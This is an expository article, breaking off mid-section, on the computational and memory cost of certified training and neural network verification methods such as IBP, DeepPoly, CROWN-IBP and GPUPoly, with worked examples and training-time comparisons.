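# The computing and energy cost of certified training and neural network verification

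## What certifying a neural network means and how its cost is counted

Neural network verification uses a computer program to prove that a neural network behaves as intended for every input in some region, whereas ordinary testing checks only a sample. Certified training trains networks so that such proofs are easier to find. Most research on certified training concerns image classifiers, and the property to prove is that small changes to an image cannot change the label the network assigns to it. "Certified" means that there is a mathematical guarantee about the network's outputs, not that a regulator has approved the network. Both techniques take more computation than ordinary training and use, and how much more depends largely on how closely the program tracks what the network can output.

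### Adversarial examples and local robustness

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, the colour values of its pixels. Layers of simple arithmetic turn that list into one score per class, called a logit, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that a deliberately chosen change, too small for a person to see, could switch the prediction, and named the altered pictures "adversarial examples". Networks with different numbers of layers and different training data misclassified many of the same pictures, so the errors were not specific to one training run. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks often get these pictures wrong with high confidence. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives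 the example of a network that labels a photograph of a panda correctly but gives a different label to a second photograph that looks identical to the human eye.

Local robustness is the absence of adversarial examples near one input. For an image x with correct label y, the perturbation radius ε is the most that any single colour value may change. The box B(x, ε) contains every image x′ whose colour values all lie within ε of those in x. The network is locally robust at x if it gives the label y to every image in the box. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, so a radius of 2/255 lets each value change by up to two steps, all at once and in any combination.

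The same condition is easier to compute with when written in terms of margins. The margin for a wrong class is the logit of the correct class minus the logit of that wrong class. The network is robust at x exactly when the smallest margin, over all wrong classes and all images in the box, is positive, so a verifier only needs to determine the sign of that minimum.

The guarantee is local, so a proof for one photograph of a panda covers only that photograph's box. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, note that global properties, which do not depend on a particular test input, would give stronger guarantees. Global properties are hard to write down for images because a single pixel has no clear meaning.

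Checking every image in the box is infeasible. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) calculate in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* that for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, there would be 2^784 images to check even if each pixel could take only two values. The usual substitute is an attack, which searches for an image that the network misclassifies. The most common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly changes the image slightly in the direction that most increases the network's error and moves it back into the box whenever it leaves.

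A failed attack does not prove that no attack can succeed, however. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) ran PGD on a handwritten eight for 200 steps from each of ten random starting points. The network still labelled the worst image PGD found as "eight", but exhaustive search found an image within the same perturbation limits that the network labelled as "two".

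### Verifiers and the accuracy they certify

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property for the whole box. The verifier described in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". A verifier is sound if it never returns "verified" for a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves or disproves the property. Complete verification takes a lot of computation because the exact problem is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise.

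Incomplete verifiers are sound but not complete. They replace the exact set of outputs with a convex relaxation, which is a simpler set that contains it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states as a theorem that if every margin is positive on the larger set, every margin is also positive on the exact set. The converse does not hold, because a negative margin in the larger set may belong to an output that the network can never produce. A verifier that finds a negative margin there should therefore return "unknown".

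A verifier that is sound for exact numbers can be unsound on a computer, because networks calculate with rounded numbers. Singh, Gehr and colleagues point out that two earlier verifiers had this flaw.

Summarising a certified network takes two figures. Natural accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved local robustness at the chosen radius. A network that gives every picture the same label is perfectly robust but useless as a classifier, and with ten equally common classes its natural and certified accuracy are both 10%. Papers often also report adversarial accuracy, the share of inputs that stay correctly classified under a particular attack. The true share of inputs that are both correctly classified and robust lies between certified and adversarial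 accuracy, because the verifier's analysis can be too coarse to prove robustness that holds, and an attack can miss a change that would cause an error.

Certified accuracy depends partly on the computing budget, because complete verifiers are run with a time limit. Gowal and colleagues set a limit for each image and, when a fallback method that needed less computation also failed, counted the image as if an attack had succeeded. A longer limit can raise a network's certified accuracy without changing its weights. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) object in *CTBENCH* that researchers often compare training methods using published numbers from different verifiers and budgets, which makes it hard to tell whether a higher score comes from better training or a larger verification budget.

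### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a number that is large when the correct class scores poorly against the others. Training for robustness aims at the worst loss anywhere in the box:

minimise, over the weights, the average over training pairs (x, y) of [ max over x′ in B(x, ε) of L(f(x′), y) ]

Here f(x′) stands for the network's logits on x′ and L for the loss. The inner maximum is as hard to compute exactly as the verification problem, so practical methods approximate it. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, sets out the two available approximations, one on each side of the true value:

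L(f(a), y) ≤ max over x′ in B(x, ε) of L(f(x′), y) ≤ L(−m, y)

On the left, a is the image that an attack found. Because a lies in the box, its loss cannot exceed the maximum. On the right, m is the list of lower bounds on the margins that an incomplete verifier computed. The usual loss, cross-entropy, depends only on differences between logits and rises as any margin shrinks, so using lower bounds in place of the true margins can only overestimate the loss.

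Adversarial training lowers the left-hand side. The resulting networks resist the attacks used in training and often other attacks, but the box may still contain a worse image, and verifiers usually cannot rule this out in reasonable time. Certified training in its original form lowers the right-hand side. If that side is low enough, the true worst case must also be low, and the bounds used in training already prove it.

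Many newer methods fall between the two sides. Their training loss is no longer a guaranteed upper bound, so *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes this kind of solution as unsound but favourable. This does not weaken the final certificate, because a sound verifier produces the proof after training, and the proof holds however the network was trained.

### Interval bound propagation

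Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the way to get the right-hand side that takes the least computation. It computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each neuron, layer by layer, starting from x − ε and x + ε at the input.

Most layers consist of an affine step, which multiplies the incoming values by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector b, followed by a ReLU. For the affine step, Gowal and colleagues rewrite each interval as a centre μ = (l + u)/2 and a radius r = (u − l)/2. Then:

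μ′ = Wμ + b

r′ = |W| r

l′ = μ′ − r′ and u′ = μ′ + r′

|W| is W with every minus sign removed. In the worst case, every input sits at the end of its interval that pushes the output in the same direction, so the contributions add up whatever the signs of the weights. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the bounds on its output are max(0, l) and max(0, u).

At the last layer, the program takes the lower bound on the correct class's logit and the upper bound on every other logit. If the correct class has the highest value, the image is certified. During training, the loss computed from these values serves as the upper bound on the worst-case loss. Gowal and colleagues tighten this bound a little by bounding the difference between two logits directly instead of bounding each logit separately.

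An affine layer needs two matrix multiplications under this scheme instead of the usual one, so bounding a whole box takes about as much computation as running the network twice. The scheme loses precision, as a very small example shows. The network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere in [−1, 1]. Its first layer computes y1 = x1 + x2 and y2 = x1 − x2, and its output is ReLU(y1) + ReLU(y2). Singh, Gehr and colleagues use the same opening steps in their example explaining DeepPoly, a tighter relaxation that takes more computation.

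Both inputs have centre 0 and radius 1. Every weight in the first layer is 1 or −1, so |W| contains only ones, and y1 and y2 each get centre 0 and radius 2.

| Quantity | Interval from IBP | True range |
|---|---|---|
| y1 = x1 + x2 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| y2 = x1 − x2 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| ReLU(y1) | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| ReLU(y2) | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| Output | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |

Every interval before the last line is exact. An output of 4 would need y1 = 2 and y2 = 2, but the first requires x2 = 1 and the second requires x2 = −1. The true maximum is 2, because when y1 and y2 are both positive their sum is 2·x1, which is at most 2, and when at most one is positive the output is also at most 2. The whole error arises because IBP keeps a range for each neuron but discards how the neurons depend on each other.

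IBP can prove the property that the output never exceeds 5. If the limit is 1 instead of 5, the property is false, and the input (1, 1), with output 2, is a counterexample. If the limit is 3, the property is true, but IBP cannot prove it.

In that last case, we can prove the property by splitting the range of x2 at zero and running IBP on each half. Each run gives an upper bound of 3, and together they prove the property with twice the computation. Splitting the range into four pieces lowers the bound to 2.5, and eight pieces lower it to 2.25, so each further halving of the error doubles the computation. Branch-and-bound verifiers use this principle to split a hard problem into easier cases, although on ReLU networks they usually split on whether a neuron is on or off.

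Certified training changes the network instead. In the example, subtracting 2 from y2 ensures that y2 is never positive, so its ReLU always outputs zero. The true maximum is still 2, and IBP now finds it exactly, but the network has lost the use of a neuron and computes a simpler function. Mao and colleagues cite earlier work showing that IBP training systematically switches neurons off in full-scale networks, too, to gain precision. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, observe that networks from certified training generally do far worse on unmodified inputs than conventionally trained ones. Counts of processor time leave out this loss of natural accuracy.

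### The units of cost

A convenient unit for the computing cost of training is T, the cost of one standard training step. A step consists of a forward pass, which computes the network's outputs for a batch of training images, and a backward pass, which computes how to adjust the weights. Mao and colleagues count 2T for a step of IBP training and (M + 1)T for a step of adversarial training with M attack steps. Counting in T removes the hardware from the comparison, but it also hides the network's size, since T grows with the network.

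Small multiples of T matter because training repeats them so often. Singh, Laurel and colleagues point out that a verifier uses more computation during training than afterwards, because every iteration calls it. A verifier fast enough to certify a finished network can therefore be too slow to use in training. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Mao and colleagues trained for 160 passes through the training images at radius 2/255, which required bounding about eight million boxes. Certifying the finished network involves bounding at most 10,000.

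Whole runs are easier to compare in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour, so eight processors running for three hours use 24 GPU-hours. Unlike T, this unit depends on the hardware. Mao and colleagues ran some of their benchmarks on one model of Nvidia card and the rest on another, and the two cards do different amounts of work in an hour.

Tuning multiplies the computation and energy that certified training requires. Certified training has many hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training starts, such as the weight of the certified loss relative to the ordinary loss. For one method, Mao and colleagues list six candidate values for one setting, four for another and three for a third in most of their benchmarks. Trying every combination of these three settings alone would take 72 complete trainings, so they narrow the search by judgement where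 they can. The trade-off between natural and certified accuracy adds more training, because no single setting is best for every user. Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers should map the whole range of good compromises, which requires training a separate network for each one.

Proving robustness for the test inputs takes additional computing time, which is much harder to predict. The total is the sum of the proof times for all the images, and one image may need a single IBP pass while another runs until the time limit. With the 1,000-second limit that both Mao and colleagues and Kaulen and colleagues use, verifying 10,000 images one at a time takes at most about 2,800 GPU-hours. The actual time is lower because Mao and colleagues, for instance, try fast incomplete verifiers first and run the complete one only on the images left unresolved. Verification time also limits how networks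 are tuned. Kaulen and colleagues found it infeasible to run complete verification on every candidate network, so their search uses the incomplete verifiers and reserves the complete one for selected finalists.

Memory should be counted separately from running time, because a run that needs more memory than the processor has will stop unless someone shrinks the batch or the network. IBP needs only two numbers per neuron, while tighter methods also store formulas that relate each neuron to earlier ones. For these tighter methods, *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) gives up some precision to save both memory and running time.

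## Why DeepPoly bounds cost far more than ordinary training

DeepPoly stores the same two numbers per neuron as IBP and adds two linear formulas, one that never exceeds the neuron's value and one that never falls below it. The formulas refer to neurons in earlier layers, so they preserve much of the dependence between neurons that IBP discards. Singh, Gehr and colleagues published DeepPoly in 2019, a year after a method called CROWN appeared. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes the two as mathematically identical. Nearly all of the computation goes into combining the formulas across layers rather than writing them down.

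### Two lines around each ReLU

DeepPoly represents affine layers exactly because they are already linear, and it approximates only some ReLUs. Let v be the value that enters a ReLU, and let l and u be the lower and upper bounds of v over the box. The ReLU outputs v unchanged if l is at least 0, and outputs zero if u is at most 0. Both cases are linear, so DeepPoly represents them exactly too.

In the remaining case l is negative and u is positive, and the neuron is unstable: some inputs in the box switch it on and others switch it off. The graph of the ReLU then bends inside the interval, and DeepPoly encloses it between two straight lines:

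λv ≤ ReLU(v) ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the two end points of the graph, and no straight line above the graph is lower anywhere in the interval. The lower line passes through the origin with slope λ. Any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, and DeepPoly uses whichever of 0 and 1 leaves the smaller area between the two lines. The area is u(u − l)/2 with slope 0 and |l|(u − l)/2 with slope 1, so DeepPoly sets λ to 1 when u is greater than |l|, and to 0 otherwise. For a neuron with the range [−1, 3], the area is 6 with slope 0 and 2 with slope 1.

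This rule treats each neuron separately, so it does not always give the best bound on the network's output. A variant called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes to improve that bound. When Balauca and colleagues trained a very small network with it, they allowed only one adjustment per batch, and even that doubled the computation.

### Substituting back to the input

In the two-input example, y1 = x1 + x2 and y2 = x1 − x2 both lie in [−2, 2], and the output is ReLU(y1) + ReLU(y2). With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper line for each ReLU is v/2 + 1. Adding the two lines gives:

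ReLU(y1) + ReLU(y2) ≤ (y1 + y2)/2 + 2

Inserting the largest possible y1 and y2 at this point gives 4, which is no better than IBP. The improvement comes from replacing y1 and y2 with their definitions:

(y1 + y2)/2 + 2 = ((x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2))/2 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

The two x2 terms cancel, so the bound falls to 3, compared with 4 for IBP and a true maximum of 2. DeepPoly can therefore prove in a single run that the output never exceeds 3, whereas IBP had to split the range of x2 to do so. The remaining error arises because the straight lines only approximate the ReLUs. For instance, when x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, both ReLUs output 1 but both upper lines are at 1.5.

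Because u and |l| are equal, DeepPoly uses slope 0 for the lower bound, which gives an exact minimum of 0 for the output. Slope 1 would leave the same area for each neuron, but its bound, y1 + y2 = 2·x1, can be as low as −2.

Replacing neurons with their formulas in this way is called back-substitution. In a deeper network, the program starts from a neuron's formula in terms of the previous layer. To find an upper bound, it replaces each ReLU that has a positive coefficient with its upper line and each ReLU that has a negative coefficient with its lower line. It then substitutes the affine formulas of the layer before, collects the terms, and repeats these steps until only inputs are left. Finally, it sets each input to whichever end of its interval makes the result largest. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) describes a version that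 also computes a bound at every intermediate layer and keeps the smallest one.

One pass of back-substitution from the output would take a manageable amount of compute, but the two lines around a ReLU depend on l and u, so the program needs bounds on a neuron before it can draw them. Suppose a further layer in the example subtracts 3 from the sum and applies another ReLU. IBP gives the range [−3, 1] for the input to this ReLU, so the neuron looks unstable. DeepPoly gives [−3, 0], so the neuron is always off and needs no approximation. Loose bounds in early layers make neurons look unstable when they are not, and the approximations for those neurons loosen the bounds on every later layer.

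DeepPoly therefore runs back-substitution for every neuron in every hidden layer after the first, layer by layer, and then for the outputs. The first hidden layer needs no substitution because its formulas already refer to the inputs. The related method CROWN-IBP avoids most of this work by taking the bounds l and u for the hidden layers from IBP.

### Counting the multiplications

In a fully connected network with n inputs and L layers of n neurons each, a forward pass multiplies a vector of n values by an n × n weight matrix at each layer. This takes Ln² multiplications in total.

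In back-substitution, each neuron has a row of n coefficients, and moving that row back through one layer means multiplying it by the layer's weight matrix, at n² multiplications. For all n neurons of a layer, this comes to n³. The ReLU steps only rescale coefficients, so their cost is negligible by comparison. A neuron in layer m has m − 1 layers before it, so the total is:

n³ × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (L − 1)) = n³L(L − 1)/2, or about L²n³/2

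This is the computation for each bound, since the upper and lower bounds use different lines and need separate coefficients. Müller and colleagues derive the same rate of growth. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) also derive it in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*. They conclude that ordinary CROWN is unsuitable for training large networks because its computation grows with the square of the depth and exceeds that of a forward pass by a factor of Ln.

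With seven layers of 1,000 neurons, a forward pass takes 7 million multiplications and back-substitution takes 21 billion per side. That is equivalent to 3,000 forward passes per side, or 6,000 for both, whereas IBP takes about two. If the last layer has only ten outputs, as in a ten-class classifier, the figure is still about 2,500 per side, because most of the multiplications are for the hidden layers.

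The ratio of DeepPoly's computation to that of a forward pass is n(L − 1)/2, so it also rises with the size of the network. Doubling the width multiplies the computation for a forward pass by four and for DeepPoly by eight. Doubling the depth multiplies the computation for a forward pass by two and for DeepPoly by roughly four.

The backward pass in ordinary training also sends information backwards through the network, but much less of it. Müller and colleagues point out that the backward pass starts from a single number, the loss, and usually only at the last layer. Back-substitution starts at every layer, with one row of coefficients for each neuron there, and has to be repeated for every image because the bounds l and u, and therefore the lines, differ between images.

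### What convolutions change

Image classifiers mostly use convolutional layers, where each neuron takes input from only a small window of the previous layer and all windows share the same weights. Because the windows are small, most entries in the weight matrix are zero. A forward pass skips these zeros, and back-substitution can in principle skip them too.

The saving shrinks with every step back, because the windows overlap and widen. Suppose a neuron depends on a window W neurons wide in a layer whose filter is f wide and whose stride, the distance between the windows of neighbouring neurons, is s. It then depends on a window (W − 1)s + f wide in the layer before. Balauca and colleagues ran their larger experiments on CNN5, which has three convolutional layers, a fully connected layer of 512 neurons and an output layer. On the 32 × 32 images of CIFAR-10, a neuron in the third layer depends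 on a 4 × 4 window of the second layer, a 10 × 10 window of the first layer and 23 × 23 pixels, about half the image. Every neuron in the fully connected layer depends on the whole image.

Counting only nonzero products, a forward pass through CNN5 takes just under 1 million multiplications. Back-substitution takes about 480 million for each side of the bounds, as many as about 500 forward passes. The 512 neurons of the fully connected layer account for about three quarters of that, because their coefficients must be propagated back through all three convolutional layers.

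Reaching this count in practice is hard. Zhang and colleagues explain that GPUs had no efficient operation for multiplying two convolutions into one matrix. Programs either wrote out at least one convolution as a full matrix or used sparse-matrix formats, and both approaches used the hardware poorly. For example, the first layer of CNN5 has 1,200 weights, but written out as a full matrix it has 12.6 million entries, almost all zero. Writing out every convolution this way would raise the number of multiplications in back-substitution about sixtyfold.

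### Memory for gradients

To compute gradients, which measure how strongly each weight affects the loss, the backward pass needs the intermediate results of the computation. These are two numbers per neuron in IBP, but in DeepPoly they include the coefficient matrices from every step of back-substitution.

The seven-layer network with 1,000 neurons per layer produces 21 such matrices per side, each with a million coefficients. At four bytes per number, the matrices for both sides take 168 megabytes for one image and about 21 gigabytes for a batch of 128 images. The IBP bounds for the same batch take about 7 megabytes. The Nvidia L4 cards that Balauca and colleagues used for much of their work have 24 gigabytes of memory.

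A verifier has less of this problem because it can discard each matrix once it has computed the next. It can also process a layer's neurons in smaller groups, as Müller and colleagues do when a matrix does not fit in the card's memory. A training program could discard the matrices and recompute them when needed, but that would lengthen an already long running time.

Researchers have found memory to be a constraint in practice. *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification* (Faza, Wauters and colleagues, 2026) found that a widely available implementation of CROWN needed substantially more memory than IBP. Müller and colleagues left a GPU version of full CROWN out of their comparison because it ran out of memory on most of their networks, even though they were only verifying the networks and their GPU had 16 gigabytes of memory.

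### Measured training times

Balauca and colleagues trained CNN5 with DeepPoly bounds and a technique called smoothing, which averages the gradients from two randomly altered copies of the weights. Smoothing improved accuracy but, by their account, doubled the computation. On eight L4 cards, one epoch (a single pass through the training images) took 7.5 minutes on MNIST and 16 minutes on CIFAR-10. On TinyImageNet, which has larger photographs, an epoch took 41 minutes on eight of the more powerful A100 cards.

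A whole run takes the time per epoch multiplied by the number of epochs, and DeepPoly without smoothing takes roughly half that. The last column lists IBP times for the same network on a single L4 card.

| Dataset | DeepPoly with smoothing, GPU-hours per epoch | Epochs | Whole run, GPU-hours | Without smoothing, GPU-hours (estimate) | Whole IBP run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 70 | 70 | 35 | 10 minutes |
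| CIFAR-10 | 2.2 | 160 | about 350 | about 175 | 1 hour |
| TinyImageNet | 5.5 (A100) | 160 | 880 (A100) | 440 (A100) | 2 hours 20 minutes |

DeepPoly without smoothing therefore takes about 210 times as many GPU-hours as IBP on MNIST and about 175 times as many on CIFAR-10, or roughly 200 times as many overall. The two methods ran on different cards for TinyImageNet, so a ratio would mean little. If a step of IBP training takes 2T, a DeepPoly step takes roughly 400T. Adversarial training of CNN5 on CIFAR-10 took an hour and a half on one L4 card, so DeepPoly also needs over 100 times as many GPU-hours as adversarial training.

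These factors are estimates that assume all epochs take equally long and smoothing exactly doubles the computation. They also compare eight cards with one, and splitting a batch among cards adds communication and waiting, which probably makes DeepPoly look somewhat worse than it is. The order of magnitude is still believable, because Zhang and colleagues independently report that methods of this type can slow training by a factor of hundreds.

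The gap for CNN5 is larger when counted in multiplications. DeepPoly needs about 500 forward passes for each of two sides and IBP needs two in total, a factor of about 500. The measured factor is lower, probably because arithmetic did not limit the speed of the IBP run. On CIFAR-10, that run bounded about 2,200 images per second at about 2 million multiplications each. That is about 4 billion multiplications per second, excluding gradients, on hardware that can do trillions. Most of the hour must have gone into loading images, moving data and starting operations. A DeepPoly step has the same overheads, but they are a small part of its work. Zhang and colleagues also observed that IBP uses a GPU less fully than a method with more arithmetic per image.

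By the same count, the DeepPoly run performed about 12 billion multiplications per second on each card, also far below what the hardware can do. Better software could therefore make DeepPoly training considerably faster, at least on networks of this size.

The gap is much smaller on very small networks. In a first test, Faza and colleagues used a laptop to train networks with three hidden layers of 16 neurons to fit a simple function with one input and one output. CROWN training took 7 to 8.5 times as long as IBP training. Counting multiplications for that network gives a predicted factor of about 9, although software overhead may affect training time more than the arithmetic does at this size.

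The gap widens on larger networks. Balauca and colleagues also trained a wider CNN5, with four times as many filters in each convolutional layer and 1.25 million parameters (weights and other trained values). An epoch on CIFAR-10 took 33 minutes on eight A100 cards, so 160 epochs would take 88 hours, or about 700 GPU-hours. Most research on certified training compares methods on CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network. Its CIFAR-10 version has 17.2 million parameters, almost 14 times as many as the wider CNN5. Balauca and colleagues write that training CNN7 was "still infeasible" because evaluating DeepPoly on it takes so much computation.

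They also tried a training method that needs no gradients, so it doesn't have to store the matrices for backpropagation. It estimates how to improve the weights by computing the loss for many slightly altered copies of them. They estimated it would take 48 GPU-hours per epoch for CNN5 on CIFAR-10, over 20 times as many as the version with gradients, and used it only on smaller networks.

### Estimating the bounds with random projections

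Researchers tried to reduce this computation well before these measurements. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) started from an earlier method by Wong and Kolter that also bounds each ReLU with two lines, and replaced part of the exact calculation with a random estimate.

Back-substitution ends with a bound on the neuron that is a linear formula in the inputs, with coefficients a1, a2 and so on. The formula's largest value over a box of radius ε is its value at the centre plus ε(|a1| + |a2| + …). The idea relies on the fact that this step uses the sum of the absolute coefficients, not the individual ones. In the example, the formula x1 + 2 has coefficients 1 and 0, its value at the centre is 2 and the radius is 1, so the bound is 2 + 1 × (1 + 0) = 3.

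The program can estimate this sum without computing the coefficients by using the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution in which extreme values are common. If each coefficient is multiplied by an independent random number from the standard Cauchy distribution, the sum of the products follows a Cauchy distribution stretched by a factor of exactly |a1| + |a2| + …. The median absolute value of a standard Cauchy number is 1, so the median absolute result over many draws estimates that factor.

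The program can make such a draw for all the neurons in a layer at once by feeding random numbers forward through a linear version of the network, in which each unstable ReLU multiplies its input by a fixed slope. This takes about as long as one forward pass. Similar draws that start at the hidden layers estimate the constant terms that the unstable ReLUs add. The number of draws, r, replaces the number of neurons, n, as a factor in the computing time. With 50 draws and 1,000 neurons per layer, the work falls about twentyfold.

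Wong and colleagues give the lower line of each ReLU the same slope as the upper line. The slope then does not depend on the sign of a coefficient, so all neurons can share one linear network. The resulting bounds are somewhat less precise. In the example, the lower line becomes v/2 and the lower bound on the output becomes −1, whereas DeepPoly finds 0.

An estimate can be too low, so the training loss may no longer be an upper bound. Wong and colleagues therefore compute the exact bound when they test the finished network, which is feasible because testing needs no gradients. For networks where the exact bound still takes too much computation, they describe a different estimator whose bounds hold with high probability. On a small MNIST network, certifying an image with 99% probability involves 6,572 estimates, each the largest of ten repetitions with 200 draws.

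In a test on a single convolutional layer, the exact method ran out of memory at about 50,000 neurons, while the estimate still worked at 4.2 million and took under a second. On a small MNIST network, training with ten draws took less than a minute per epoch and under 700 megabytes of memory, while the exact method had needed gigabytes of memory and hours of training. The share of test images that the network misclassified or the method could not certify was 4.99% with 50 draws, only slightly above the 4.48% with exact training.

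Even so, the largest CIFAR-10 network that Wong and colleagues trained, with about 107,000 hidden neurons, took 28 minutes per epoch, or 28 hours for all 60 epochs. Zhang and colleagues later timed the method with 50 draws against IBP on one graphics card. It took about three times as long as IBP on the smallest CIFAR-10 network and 156 times as long on the slowest MNIST network, where it took about 45 hours and IBP took 17 minutes. They concluded that random projections alone would not make such methods practical for larger datasets.

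### Faster back-substitution on GPUs

Müller and colleagues wrote faster code for computing the DeepPoly bounds without changing the bounds. Their verifier, GPUPoly, first finds which earlier neurons each neuron depends on, then packs only the coefficients for those neurons into small, dense matrices, which GPUs multiply efficiently. This avoids the choice between full and sparse matrices that Zhang and colleagues describe.

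GPUPoly also stops early where it can. It first runs IBP through the whole network. If the resulting bounds show that a neuron is always on or always off, its ReLU is already linear and tighter bounds would not help, so GPUPoly skips back-substitution for that neuron. It repeats the check during back-substitution and drops each neuron once it meets this condition. The final bounds are the same as the full calculation would give.

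To protect against rounding errors, GPUPoly stores an interval for each coefficient instead of a single number, which doubles the memory and more than doubles the number of operations. It is still far faster than the original DeepPoly program, which ran on CPUs. On an MNIST network with 88,000 neurons and standard training, the median time per image fell from 271 seconds to 0.27 seconds. On a CIFAR-10 network with 230,000 neurons and certified training, it fell from 309 seconds to 4.5 milliseconds, a factor of 68,000.

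The much larger gain on the second network comes from stopping early. Certified training leaves few neurons unstable, so GPUPoly can skip most of the back-substitution. Müller and colleagues tested two versions of ResNet18, a network with 18 layers and 558,000 neurons. Verifying the version with certified training took a median of 17 milliseconds per image at radius 8/255. The version with adversarial training took 397 seconds, although the radius was only 1/500, about a sixteenth as large. Their largest network, with 34 layers and almost a million neurons, took 34.5 milliseconds, also after certified training. Even with certified training, a small number of images took orders of magnitude longer than the median because stopping early did not work for them.

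Müller and colleagues suggested that certified training might benefit from GPUPoly, but used it only for verification. Bounding the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 once would take 14 minutes at 17 milliseconds per image, or about 230 days at 397 seconds per image. Certified training has to begin with a network that is not yet easy to bound, but it usually starts with a very small radius and raises it gradually. This keeps more neurons stable in the early epochs and would let GPUPoly skip more of the work. However, training would also have to store the coefficients for the gradients, so it is unclear how much of the speed would remain.

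## Training with cheaper bounds

Researchers made certified training computationally practical mainly by doing less back-substitution, or none, and accepting looser bounds. This does not weaken the final proof, but it can lower natural and certified accuracy.

### Back-substitution from the output only

Zhang and colleagues proposed CROWN-IBP, which first runs IBP through the whole network and uses the resulting bounds l and u to draw the two lines around each unstable ReLU. It then back-substitutes once, from the margins at the output to the input, so the hidden layers need no back-substitution of their own.

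In the earlier example of a network with seven layers, 1,000 neurons per hidden layer and ten outputs, CROWN-IBP moves ten rows of coefficients back through six layers. This takes 60 million multiplications, the equivalent of about ten forward passes, and IBP adds two more. DeepPoly needs the equivalent of about 2,500 forward passes for each side of its bounds. In general, back-substitution in CROWN-IBP takes the equivalent of one forward pass per output, regardless of the network's depth or width.

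Convolutions are also easier to handle. The last layer is small and fully connected, so a GPU can propagate its few rows of coefficients backward using transposed convolution, a standard operation that doesn't require expanding a convolution into a full matrix.

In the two-input example with an extra layer, CROWN-IBP gives a looser bound than DeepPoly. The extra layer subtracts 3 from ReLU(y1) + ReLU(y2) and applies another ReLU, whose true output is always zero. IBP bounds the input v of that ReLU to [−3, 1], so CROWN-IBP treats the neuron as unstable and uses the upper line (v + 3)/4. Back-substitution then gives v ≤ x1 − 1 ≤ 0, which bounds the output by 3/4, compared with 1 for IBP alone. DeepPoly gives exactly 0 because it first bounds v by back-substitution.

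Zhang and colleagues wanted tighter bounds mostly for the early part of training, when IBP bounds are so loose that training often diverges. Their loss uses a blend of two lower bounds on the margins:

(1 − β) × (IBP bound) + β × (CROWN-IBP bound)

Both bounds are valid, so the blend is too. In most of their experiments β fell from 1 to 0 during training, so the network finished on plain IBP. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 they kept β at 1 throughout and reached a certified accuracy of 54.0%, compared with 44.1% for the earlier IBP result. Mao and colleagues later tuned both methods on a newer network and used a stronger verifier, and the gap shrank to about one percentage point.

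### Removing the factor for the number of classes

The number of outputs is not a problem with ten classes, but it becomes one with hundreds. TinyImageNet has 200 classes, so back-substitution from every margin would take about 200 forward passes per image.

In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and Zhang (2020) removed this factor with a technique they called loss fusion. Training needs only the loss, a single number, rather than the separate margins. Loss fusion therefore treats the loss formula as one more layer of the network and back-substitutes from there, with a single row of coefficients instead of one per class. The program must also enclose the loss formula between linear bounds, which Xu and colleagues' framework can do for general networks of operations, not only for stacks of affine layers and ReLUs.

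This made certified training with linear bounds possible on TinyImageNet and on Downscaled ImageNet, a lower-resolution version of a 1,000-class image dataset. Earlier methods of this type could not handle so many classes. Xu and colleagues also trained DenseNet, ResNeXt and Transformer networks, whose branching structures earlier programs did not support.

Mao and colleagues estimate that a CROWN-IBP step with loss fusion takes 4T, twice as much as an IBP step, regardless of the number of classes. Loss fusion may reduce accuracy, though. Kaulen and colleagues left it out on CIFAR-10 because CROWN-IBP generally performed better without it, and the extra computation was manageable with only ten classes.

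### Combining IBP with attacks

The newer methods don't use back-substitution. They combine IBP, which overestimates the worst-case loss, with an attack, which underestimates it. The combined estimate can be closer to the true value than either one alone.

SABR first runs a PGD attack to look for the worst image in the full box, then uses IBP to bound the output over only a small box around that image. The small box is moved inward where necessary to stay inside the full one. In the two-input example, the full box has radius 1, the true maximum is 2 and IBP gives 4. Suppose the attack finds the input (1, 0), where the output is 2, and the small box has radius 0.1. The small box's centre moves to (0.9, 0), y1 and y2 both lie in [0.7, 1.1], and IBP gives 2.2.

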